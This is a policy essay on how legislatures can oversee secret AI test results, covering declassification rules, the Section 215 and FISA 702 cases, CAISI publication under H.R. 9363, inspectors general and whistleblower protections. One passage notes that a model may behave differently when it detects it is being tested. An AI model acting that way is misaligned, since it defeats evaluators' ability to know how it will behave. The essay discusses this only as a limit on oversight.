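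The Joint Committee on Taxation is a good precedent for shared staff. Since 1926 it has employed nonpartisan economists and lawyers who serve the tax-writing committees of both chambers. Its chief of staff can obtain confidential tax returns, but the two committees write the bills. AI experts employed on the same terms could read the test logs on 9 April and give every cleared chair the same account. Twenty of them, as many as the atomic committee had, would cost about $7 million a year at $350,000 each. A chair could ignore their assessment, but the other chairs would also have it.

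This third design seems the best starting point for AI. The atomic committee's prompt information and expert staff would have been useful without its monopoly over bills and secrets, which caused most of the harm. Shared staff would still leave nobody responsible, so the law should also require one named committee in each chamber to hold a hearing within a week of any notice of a dangerous capability. If those committees repeatedly failed to do so, the case for a joint committee would be much stronger.

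## Rules that keep secrecy temporary

Any committee that receives notice of a dangerous test result will hold a secret, and somebody must decide when to release it. Many AI secrets need to be kept only for a short time. A flaw in pump-control software is harmless once every operator has installed the repair, and an enemy can learn little from a test score once the model is obsolete. Governments often keep such records secret for decades, mostly because no official has to decide whether to release them.

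### How a temporary secret becomes permanent

Officials classify too much because releasing a harmful document may end their career, while withholding a harmless one carries almost no risk. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classified material did not need protection. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, put the share at three-quarters of the classified papers he had read. These are guesses, though both people had seen a great many files. Mistakes multiply when officials reuse classified information in new documents and carry over its classification. In fiscal 2016 federal agencies reported about 39,000 original decisions to classify and some 55 million of these derivative ones.

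Officials can easily end up renewing secrecy out of habit, although regular renewal is meant to make them reconsider it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid inventors to disclose an invention that a defence agency considers dangerous. Each order lasts at most a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

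Most classified records have a date on which their classification ends. Under Executive Order 13526, records of lasting historical value generally lose their protection at the end of the year in which they turn 25, so a test file from December 2026 would open on 31 December 2051. Agencies can exempt several kinds of information, including anything that would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The official who classifies a record can set an earlier date, but otherwise nobody has to review the record again unless someone asks. Anyone may request a review, but they have to know that the document exists. They can appeal the result to an interagency panel, which has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on.

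Company confidentiality has no equivalent of the 25-year rule. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, however old the secrets are. If a test file contains both classified information and company secrets, the government can declassify its own part and still be unable to publish the file.

Legislators who have read a file may know that the reason for keeping it secret no longer applies or was never good, but they usually can't explain this to anyone without describing what they read. In the best-known American case, the public went seven years without learning how the government interpreted a published law.

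### Section 215 and the phone records

Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side, for an order to produce "any tangible things" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. In 2006 Congress added that the FBI must show reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation", which an ordinary reader would have taken to mean records about a suspect, such as a hotel bill.

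On 24 May 2006 the court accepted a far wider reading. The NSA wanted the numbers, time and length of nearly every telephone call to, from or within the United States, but not the conversation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some part of it would be, and the NSA couldn't know in advance which part. The court ordered telephone companies to hand over new records every day. Until August 2013, no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed this. By then 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times.

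Some members of Congress knew much more than others. The intelligence committees had received briefings. Before the 2010 and 2011 votes on renewing section 215, the Justice Department supplied a classified description for all members to read in a secure room. The Senate committee made it available both times. The House committee offered briefings instead of circulating the 2011 version. As a result, many members first elected the previous November voted without having seen a written account.

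Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew what the programme did but could not describe it publicly. On 26 May 2011 he warned the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, they would be "stunned" and "angry". Both chambers extended the law for four years that day. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden had sent the question a day ahead and knew the answer was false, but correcting it would have revealed the programme. Twelve weeks later the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

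The secret reading met strong objections once it became public. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, the Patriot Act's main author, said Congress had never intended it. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that section 215 did not authorise the collection. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the government's reading in May 2015. One district judge had earlier upheld the programme, so the reading was not absurd. But Congress had renewed the law twice while most voters, and some members, thought it meant something else.

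The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended bulk collection under section 215. Telephone companies kept their own records, and the government had to request them with a "specific selection term" such as a phone number. The act also had the court name outside lawyers who could argue against the government in significant cases. It required the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion containing a significant interpretation of law for possible release, and to publish a summary if the opinion was too dangerous to release.

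Senators had asked for something like this before the leak. FAS's *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions* (2013) describes a letter that Dianne Feinstein, Wyden and two colleagues sent that February, asking the court for summaries it could publish. The presiding judge replied that facts and legal analysis were usually too intertwined for a summary to be meaningful. But by September 2013 the government had released several redacted opinions that outsiders could understand.

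### A secret opinion and an expired law

The duty to publish opinions has since failed when Congress needed it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, without an individual court order for each target. Wyden (2026) told the Senate in *FISA* that on 17 March 2026 the surveillance court had found major compliance problems with the programme. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, the court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. The court still approved another year of surveillance.

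Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chair and Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the executive to release the opinion within 15 days so that senators could read it before voting on renewal. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. The executive did not release the opinion by the 15 May deadline. Wyden then left a classified letter about the findings in a secure Senate room and urged colleagues to read it there.

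The statutory deadline also failed. In its own documentation, the administration promises to review an opinion within 180 days of its issue, which meant by 13 September. Under Section 1872 of Title 50, the 180 days run from the start of the review, so officials might claim more time. However, the Cotton–Warner letter, which Senator Wyden's office dates to 1 May, described the review as already under way. Even if the review had begun that day, the limit would have expired on 28 October. The opinion was still secret on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff had given the administration until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible.

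Meanwhile, the House had failed to pass a short extension of the surveillance law, section 702, on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day. Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Two Senate committee chairs had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The current court orders last until 17 March 2027, nine months after the sunset, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress arrived, and supporters hoped to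 attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The expiry date gave Congress some bargaining power, but members did not obtain the opinion as a result.

Wyden has also complained of a separate secret interpretation of section 702, which several administrations have relied on and which the Director of National Intelligence refused to make public. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* compares this warning with his 2011 warning, which proved accurate. People who have not seen the interpretation cannot judge whether the new warning is as serious.

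### Deeks's double black box

New technology can change the effect of an old legal interpretation. A law that lets the government collect scattered records allows much more once software can assemble them into an account of a person's life. Wyden told the Senate in April that he had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyse information on Americans from bulk surveillance, and none denied it.

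In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls national security decisions a black box because outsiders can see neither the facts nor the reasoning. An AI system is a second black box, since even its users may be unable to explain how it reached a result. A security clearance helps an overseer less when a secret institution relies on such a system, because a cleared lawyer can read the file and still not know why the system picked a target.

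*Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes several practical difficulties that follow. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or whether an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, so they might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that they may not want to investigate, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

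Deeks's main remedy is a framework statute that would restrict high-risk AI systems in national security, ban AI from nuclear command and control, and require reports to Congress like those on covert action and risky cyber operations. Certain decisions would trigger a notice modelled on the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law under which presidents report sending forces into combat. Deeks also favours a joint congressional committee on AI, an expert board with access to secrets, and "radical transparency" from the executive about how it plans to use these systems.

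Patel, a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, agrees about the problem but doubts some of the proposed remedies. Notice rules are a poor fit for a battlefield system that runs all day, because Congress would have to decide which of the system's many outputs deserve a notice. Congress might also lack the expertise to understand what it received, and public explanations could be boilerplate. Patel wants more specific disclosure, such as declassification reviews of the inventories of high-impact AI systems that an October 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to keep.

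The argument applies to some of an AI safety agency's claims more than others. A tester can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network without understanding the model's inner workings, so test results are easier to check than a targeting decision. For those results, secrecy is a larger obstacle than opacity. Opacity matters more when the agency claims that a model will behave as well in use as it did in the laboratory. A model may act differently when it detects a test, so even a committee that had read the whole file could not be sure the claim was true.

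### Safeguards and ways round them

**A mandatory public version.** A law can require every secret report to come with a public one that reaches the same conclusions. The usual way to evade this requirement is to put the awkward part in a classified annex. The privacy board's 2023 report on section 702 had such an annex, and Senator Wyden's office says it contained the interpretation that worries him. The public version should at least list the subject of each item in the annex. A GAO auditor with a security clearance could then compare the two versions.

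Executive Order 13526 already requires a written reason for each original decision to classify, but an official can satisfy it by citing one of the order's categories, such as intelligence methods. Courts have often demanded more in Freedom of Information Act lawsuits. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), agencies have commonly had to list the documents they withhold and justify each one. A useful reason names the harm and explains how publication would cause it. Agencies can still paste the same paragraph into every entry, so a committee should pick ten entries at random each year and question the people who wrote them.

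The classifier is supposed to choose a date or event for declassification. If neither is possible, the order sets a period of ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive material. Officials can delay release by choosing the longest period or an event that nobody can observe, such as the end of a threat. They can also control when the period starts, as with the review of surveillance opinions. For AI tests, the period should start on the day the test ends, and two years would be a sensible default.

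A rule can require someone other than the original classifier to decide whether to renew secrecy, because a fresh reviewer has no earlier decision to defend. The 14 judges who approved the phone-records programme were also fresh reviewers, but they heard only from the government. Reviewers also need enough time and someone to argue for release. Suppose an agency classifies 12 results a year and has each one reviewed every two years. If reviewers release half of what they see, the number of secrets levels off at 48, with 24 reviews a year. If they release nothing, the agency has 120 secrets after ten years and 60 reviews to do that year. With that many files, reviewers will probably renew most of them without reading them.

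**Published counts.** Published totals can reveal a problem without disclosing secrets. Under the 2015 reforms, the intelligence agencies reported that the NSA had received about 151 million call records in 2016 while pursuing 42 targets, and 534 million in 2017 while pursuing 40. In 2018 the NSA deleted its records after finding that companies had sent some it had no right to receive, and it later stopped the programme. But totals don't show why a number changed. Wyden complained in April that the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which can involve politicians and journalists, had more than tripled in a year and that the bureau would not say why. Agencies can also change what they count. The government's classification office stopped publishing its totals after 2017, partly because the figures were unreliable.

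**Publication of legal interpretations.** An agency can protect its methods without hiding what it thinks the law allows. In 2006, the government could have disclosed that it considered records of innocent people's calls "relevant" without naming a telephone company. Officials can avoid publishing an opinion by not writing one, and for seven years no opinion was written on the phone records. AI laws leave plenty of room for similar secret interpretations. If the FRONTIER Act passed, for example, the Commerce Secretary could adopt a secret view of when a risk is "imminent". Congress could bar agencies from relying on a significant interpretation for more than 90 days unless they have published the legal reasoning, with facts removed where necessary.

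### A vote to disclose

Legislators can also try to release a secret themselves. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, lets the committee vote to disclose classified information it holds. The president then has five days to object personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and votes in public without revealing the secret. Clause 11 of House Rule X gives the House Intelligence Committee a similar route.

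Neither chamber is known to have overridden a president this way. Members are reluctant to take the blame for the consequences, and in 2014 the Senate committee chose to negotiate for months over its CIA interrogation study rather than use its rule. The House committee did use its rule in 2018, when its Republican majority voted on 29 January to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release four days later. The committee also voted to release the Democrats' reply, which Trump at first refused to allow and which came out with redactions on 24 February. The procedure can therefore work quickly when the president likes the contents, but Congress needs it most when he objects.

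Both rules also apply only to the intelligence committees. The two committees that would receive CAISI's reports under H.R. 9363 have no comparable procedure. Congress could extend the rules to any committee that receives classified AI test results.

A single member can also disclose secrets in congressional proceedings, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and put the rest into the record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected Gravel from prosecution for the hearing, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers.

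The clause doesn't protect members from their colleagues. Either chamber can censure members, remove them from a committee or, by a two-thirds vote, expel them. The Intercept (2026) reported that when Wyden pressed for release of the surveillance opinion in April 2026, Cotton warned of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material". Deciding whether to disclose an AI secret would be even harder, because reading out a model's answer about a nerve agent might harm people directly, while reading out a legal interpretation does not.

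### Publication under H.R. 9363

The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363 contains few of these safeguards. It leaves publication of evaluations to the director and requires no deadline, no reasons for withholding and no count of what stays secret, so another halt like the one in June 2026 would break no law. Publications would also have to follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as the director thought practicable, which is good for accuracy but adds another stage with no time limit.

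The bill's confidentiality clause could matter more. CAISI could not publish information that a company shared for CAISI's work unless the company consented, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. A promise like this is reasonable while testing is voluntary, but the bill doesn't specify whether a test result counts as information the company shared. CAISI produces the result, yet a developer could argue that the model's answers belong to the company. A cautious director would ask for consent before publishing, and the developer could then block an unwelcome finding.

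This problem would not arise with a Chinese model that CAISI had downloaded from the internet, because the developer would have shared nothing with the agency. The bill would therefore make it easier to publish findings on foreign models than on American ones, whatever the director intended. If a company had gone bankrupt, there might also be nobody able to consent.

Congress could fix most of this by stating that evaluation results belong to the agency, and by letting the agency publish them without the company's consent two years after a test, unless the company shows that publication would still reveal a trade secret. If a company refuses consent, CAISI should be free to publish the refusal.

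### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which it designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to finish moving to them in the first half of 2027.

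*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), written for Axios, describes the confusing week before the announcement. On 30 November Anthropic reported a different, theoretical attack on standards meant for the quantum era. On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate official statement that day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts had trouble judging how serious the danger was. Vague warnings can also do harm, so officials should agree on the first public version before anyone speaks.

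The case for withholding the methods is strong because attackers could use them before banks and hospitals had changed their systems. Anthropic's July post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), sensibly gave a detailed description of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, because the findings affected no system in use.

In December, however, the companies gave no date or condition for releasing what they held back. An obvious condition would be that the weaknesses had been fixed, but outsiders can't check whether an unnamed algorithm has been fixed everywhere. Some of the danger may also remain after the fix. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who had recorded old messages could still read them once the methods were published.

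The 25-year limit and the right to request a review in the executive order on classification would not normally apply to the companies' own files, because the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A law could go further, as the Atomic Energy Act does by treating certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it. Mark and Scher consider the Act a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they warn that courts would presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The Act would also be a poor model for keeping secrecy temporary, since secrecy under it has no automatic expiry date.

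The joint statement doesn't mention Congress. A committee could ask the companies in closed session to name the algorithms and agree on a written condition for release, such as the date when major browsers stop accepting them. Cryptographers outside both companies could then review the decision every year.

### One test file with four release dates

Most files contain several kinds of secret, and the whole file tends to stay closed because of its most dangerous page. Suppose CAISI finishes a test of an American model on 1 March 2027, and the file has four parts that need different treatment.

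| Part of the file | When to publish | Date | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name, the test dates, the number of attempts and the general result | At once | 15 March 2027 | Nobody, except for a short delay to the general result |
| A flaw the model found in software that controls water pumps | After a fix | When operators have installed the repair, or 30 May 2027 | An official outside CAISI, for 90 days at a time |
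| The test questions and scoring method | After some years | When CAISI retires the test, or 1 March 2030 | A cleared reviewer from GAO |
| The model's instructions for making a virus spread more easily | Perhaps never | First review on 1 March 2032, then every five years | A panel of biologists and security officials |

If CAISI announces even the general result, that a model on sale gives real help with biological weapons, it tells people who want such weapons which model to try. CAISI could publish on 15 March that it tested the model and withhold the result for up to 30 days while the developer blocks those answers. After that, the public's need to know about the danger outweighs the developer's wish for more time.

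The date for disclosing the pump software flaw follows a common practice among security researchers, who give a manufacturer about 90 days before they describe a flaw publicly. Water companies can be slow to install repairs, so an extension may be justified. Each extension should come with a written reason and the number of pumps still exposed. The test questions have to stay secret because developers could train new models on them, but that reason no longer applies once CAISI stops using the test.

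Even biologists disagree about what belongs in the last row. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing key details from two papers on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers, the board reversed itself, unanimously on one and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. Journals published both that year. So a later review can be worthwhile even for dangerous instructions, since scientists may by then have published the same method or found a vaccine. If neither has happened, the panel should renew the secrecy. Legislators would still know that the instructions exist, who has copies and what the developer did about them, and they can judge the agency's work without reading the instructions themselves.

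## Inspectors, review boards, courts and whistleblowers

Committees mostly see what officials send them, so they need other people who can look at the rest. For example, a rule that CAISI must publish a test result after two years fails if the agency leaves the test off its list. After the June 2026 halt to CAISI's publications, a committee could ask the Commerce Secretary whose order it was. An inspector could read the emails and question the staff, and a tester might know which finding had worried the officials.

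| Body | Access | Route to the legislature | Who can dismiss or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | All their agency's records; subpoenas for outsiders' documents | Reports twice a year through the agency's head, who has seven days to pass on a serious problem | The president, with 30 days' notice and reasons; some department heads can stop an audit on security grounds |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Any federal agency's records on counterterrorism | Reports at least twice a year | The president; empty seats also stop its work |
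| Advocates in the US surveillance court | The government's application and what the court thinks relevant | None, except through published opinions | The court, which decides whether to appoint one |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Whatever public bodies hold on their use of surveillance powers | Yearly report, which the prime minister can cut before sending it to Parliament | The prime minister, but normally only if both Houses vote for it |
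| Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | Can compel documents and testimony | Reports to a minister, who must table the public version within 15 sitting days | The government, for misbehaviour or incapacity; it can also leave the post empty |

The British commissioner, a senior judge, leads a group of judges who must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. The Intelligence and Security Committee can ask the commissioner to investigate something, and the commissioner must tell it whether he or she will. Australia's intelligence committee can likewise refer a law to the monitor, and in 2019 it referred a new law that let agencies order technology companies to help them get at encrypted messages. The monitor, James Renwick, took evidence from the agencies and recommended in 2020 that an independent body approve such orders.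 The committee can't examine particular operations, so it learned things from his review about how the law worked that it could not easily have found out itself. However, the monitor's post stood empty for several months in 2014 while the government tried to abolish it.

In the American surveillance court, an outside advocate stands in for the missing opposing party. Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of at least five people who have security clearances or can get them. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The advocate can't appeal but can ask the court to send a question to a higher court. A 2024 law entitles some congressional leaders to attend the hearings.

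An AI law would need such an advocate more for decisions about secrecy than for emergency orders, where the developer has strong reason to argue against the government. When an agency and a developer both want to keep a test result secret, an advocate with a security clearance could argue for publishing it.

### Who inspects CAISI

The Commerce Department's inspector general has jurisdiction over CAISI because CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce agency. The Commerce Secretary has no legal power to stop an audit there. It is unclear whether the inspector general has ever published a review of CAISI. A committee aide could quickly find out by checking the office's twice-yearly reports, which list the audits it has issued, and could ask the office what is in progress.

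What that office can examine depends on where the work is done. No inspector general covers the White House offices of Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, so the reported move of three CAISI officials there would put their new work outside any inspector general's authority. If the Pentagon ran the tests, its inspector general could examine them, but the Secretary of Defense can stop an audit to protect national security and must then tell Congress why.

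The law provides for 70 inspectors general, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them. He dismissed inspectors general at all but two of the cabinet departments that have one, and each person received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, a wire story carried by AM 920 The Answer. Congress received no notice. It had strengthened the notice requirement in 2022, after Trump's dismissals in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025). The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked the president for the missing notice and reasons but had received no reply eight months later, CBS News reported.

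Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that the president could send the notice, wait 30 days and dismiss them again, so they had not shown the kind of harm that justifies reinstatement. Government Executive (2025) quotes the ruling as calling the failure "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". Reyes left claims such as back pay for later. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the two sides were preparing in July 2026 to ask for a final judgment.

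Reyes's reasoning is hard to fault as law, but it leaves the notice rule with almost no force. The rule exists to benefit Congress, which was not a party to the case, and the people who sued could get at most money. The offices still work, though CBPP's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* reports that by autumn 2025 most of the vacated posts had no nominee and were run by career officials. An acting inspector who hopes to keep the job, or just a career, has reason to choose safe subjects. Congress could strengthen the rule by forbidding any money to be spent on a successor's pay until the notice has arrived.

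### A review board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 report found the bulk collection of phone records unlawful, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that their dismissals were void, as reported in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

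In July, about two months after the ruling, the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the reinstatement while the appeal continued. LeBlanc and Felten had argued that without them the board would lose its quorum and could not do its legal duty. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had let removals from two other boards stand for the time being despite much the same argument. That September, a dozen members of Congress filed a brief on the board's side, according to *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025).

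Their position has since weakened. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* 6–3, overturning the 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). The board's members can still argue that they are different because they investigate and advise but can't issue orders. Their case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them.

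The board's staff keep publishing under rules the board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In April 2026 they issued a report on section 702, the foreign surveillance law that was then close to expiring. They praised the programme's value and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' messages too rarely. The number of such searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A Republican appointee could reach that view in good faith, but the board had no second member with the right to read the same files and write a dissent.

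There is some evidence that PCLOB's staff can still criticise an agency. PCLOB's *Events and Press* also lists a staff report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, which found that the process lacked rigour and did little to direct resources.

The board would be of limited use for AI because its remit is counterterrorism. It could review how agencies use a model to pick terrorism suspects, but it could hardly review whether CAISI's cyber tests were any good. A new board for AI would face the *Slaughter* problem. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). That points towards a board inside the legislative branch, like GAO. The president could not dismiss its members,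 though officials could more easily refuse to give it files.

### From an employee to a committee

An employee who reports wrongdoing through an approved route makes a "protected disclosure", which superiors may not legally punish. The best-known intelligence case began on 12 August 2019, when an officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Under the rules at the time, the complaint should have reached the intelligence committees within 21 days.

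| 2019 | What happened | How an official can delay this step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | The officer files the complaint with Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies | Give staff poor information about secure ways to file |
| 26 August | Atkinson finds it urgent and credible, and sends it to Joseph Maguire, acting Director of National Intelligence | Use all 14 days, as here, or find it not credible |
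| 2 September | Maguire's seven days to forward it run out | Ask other offices for advice first, as Maguire did |
| 3 September | Justice Department lawyers advise that the complaint is not an "urgent concern" | Define the complaint out of the law |
| 9 September | Atkinson tells the committees that a complaint exists, but not what it contains | Forbid the inspector to mention it |
| 13 September | Adam Schiff, chair of the House committee, issues a subpoena | Refuse, and wait for the courts |
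| 25 September | The committees receive the complaint | |

The complaint took 44 days to reach the committees. The lawyers reasoned that a president's phone call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the director had no duty to forward the complaint. In principle, the officer could go straight to the committees if the inspector general did not pass the complaint on accurately. But the officer first had to get the director's instructions on how to do so securely, which gave the director's office a second chance to stall. Atkinson's letter of 9 September ended the deadlock, and Trump dismissed him the following April. Congress has since given the inspector general more authority to decide what is urgent.

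A CAISI tester would come under a different law, because CAISI isn't an intelligence agency. Civil service law protects a federal employee who takes classified evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases. It also protects an employee who goes directly to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Suppose CAISI and the NSA test a model together and an official falsifies the result. The tester can go directly to a congressional committee if the Commerce Department classified the file, but has to start with the inspector general if the NSA did. Congress could remove this difference for model tests with a one-sentence amendment.

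Protection also depends on who hears the case when a boss retaliates. A punished civil servant can eventually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported that, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of a board member Trump had dismissed. A tester who embarrassed the White House would therefore appeal to people the president can remove.

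### Employees of AI companies

Much of the information a committee would want is known only inside the companies. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the employee wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

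A drawback of SB 53 is its narrow definition of who is covered. An engineer on another team who sees a doctored test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 also does not include a legislature among the recipients of reports.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fix both. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties, and Representatives Obernolte and Lieu have a House version. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and reports to Congress as well as to regulators. It would cover reports of security flaws that could let someone steal a model, and of failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger even where no law had been broken. A worker could complain to the Labor Department, could go to federal court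 if the department had not decided within 180 days, and could not sign the right away in a confidentiality agreement. The bill went to committee in both chambers and, like the other AI bills, will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law.

Neither text would let a company employee hand over classified material, so the few staff with clearances who work on secret tests with the government would still need to go to an inspector general.

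### Whether more channels mean more leaks

Every channel adds people who can read a secret. If each reader of a file independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten readers and 33 per cent with forty. When the file contains a model's instructions for making a pathogen, one leak is enough to do the harm. Officials also worry that employees will use a complaint to fight a policy they merely dislike, and that a committee majority will publish whatever hurts the other party.

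The reply is that people with a serious grievance and no working channel go to the press. In 2002 Thomas Drake, an NSA official, began taking complaints about a wasteful surveillance programme to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff. The inspector's report largely supported the criticisms but stayed secret. Drake later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with serious crimes in 2010, and he eventually pleaded guilty to a minor one. The 2019 complaint also fits this pattern, because the *Washington Post* had reported its central subject a week before the committees could read it.

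Edward Snowden's case is harder to judge. He said he had raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA said it could find only one email asking a legal question. As a contractor, he also had weaker protection than an employee. Nobody can know whether a better channel would have prevented the leak. The evidence on both sides consists of a few famous cases, and there is no record of the leaks that a good channel prevented.

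The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about how many people read the secret and the second is about whether a complaint can be stopped. A law could let an employee who files a complaint with the inspector general tell one cleared committee aide that same day, but only that the complaint exists and which agency it concerns, so the aide would learn nothing worth leaking. If the complaint had not arrived after 21 days, the committee would know whom to ask about it.
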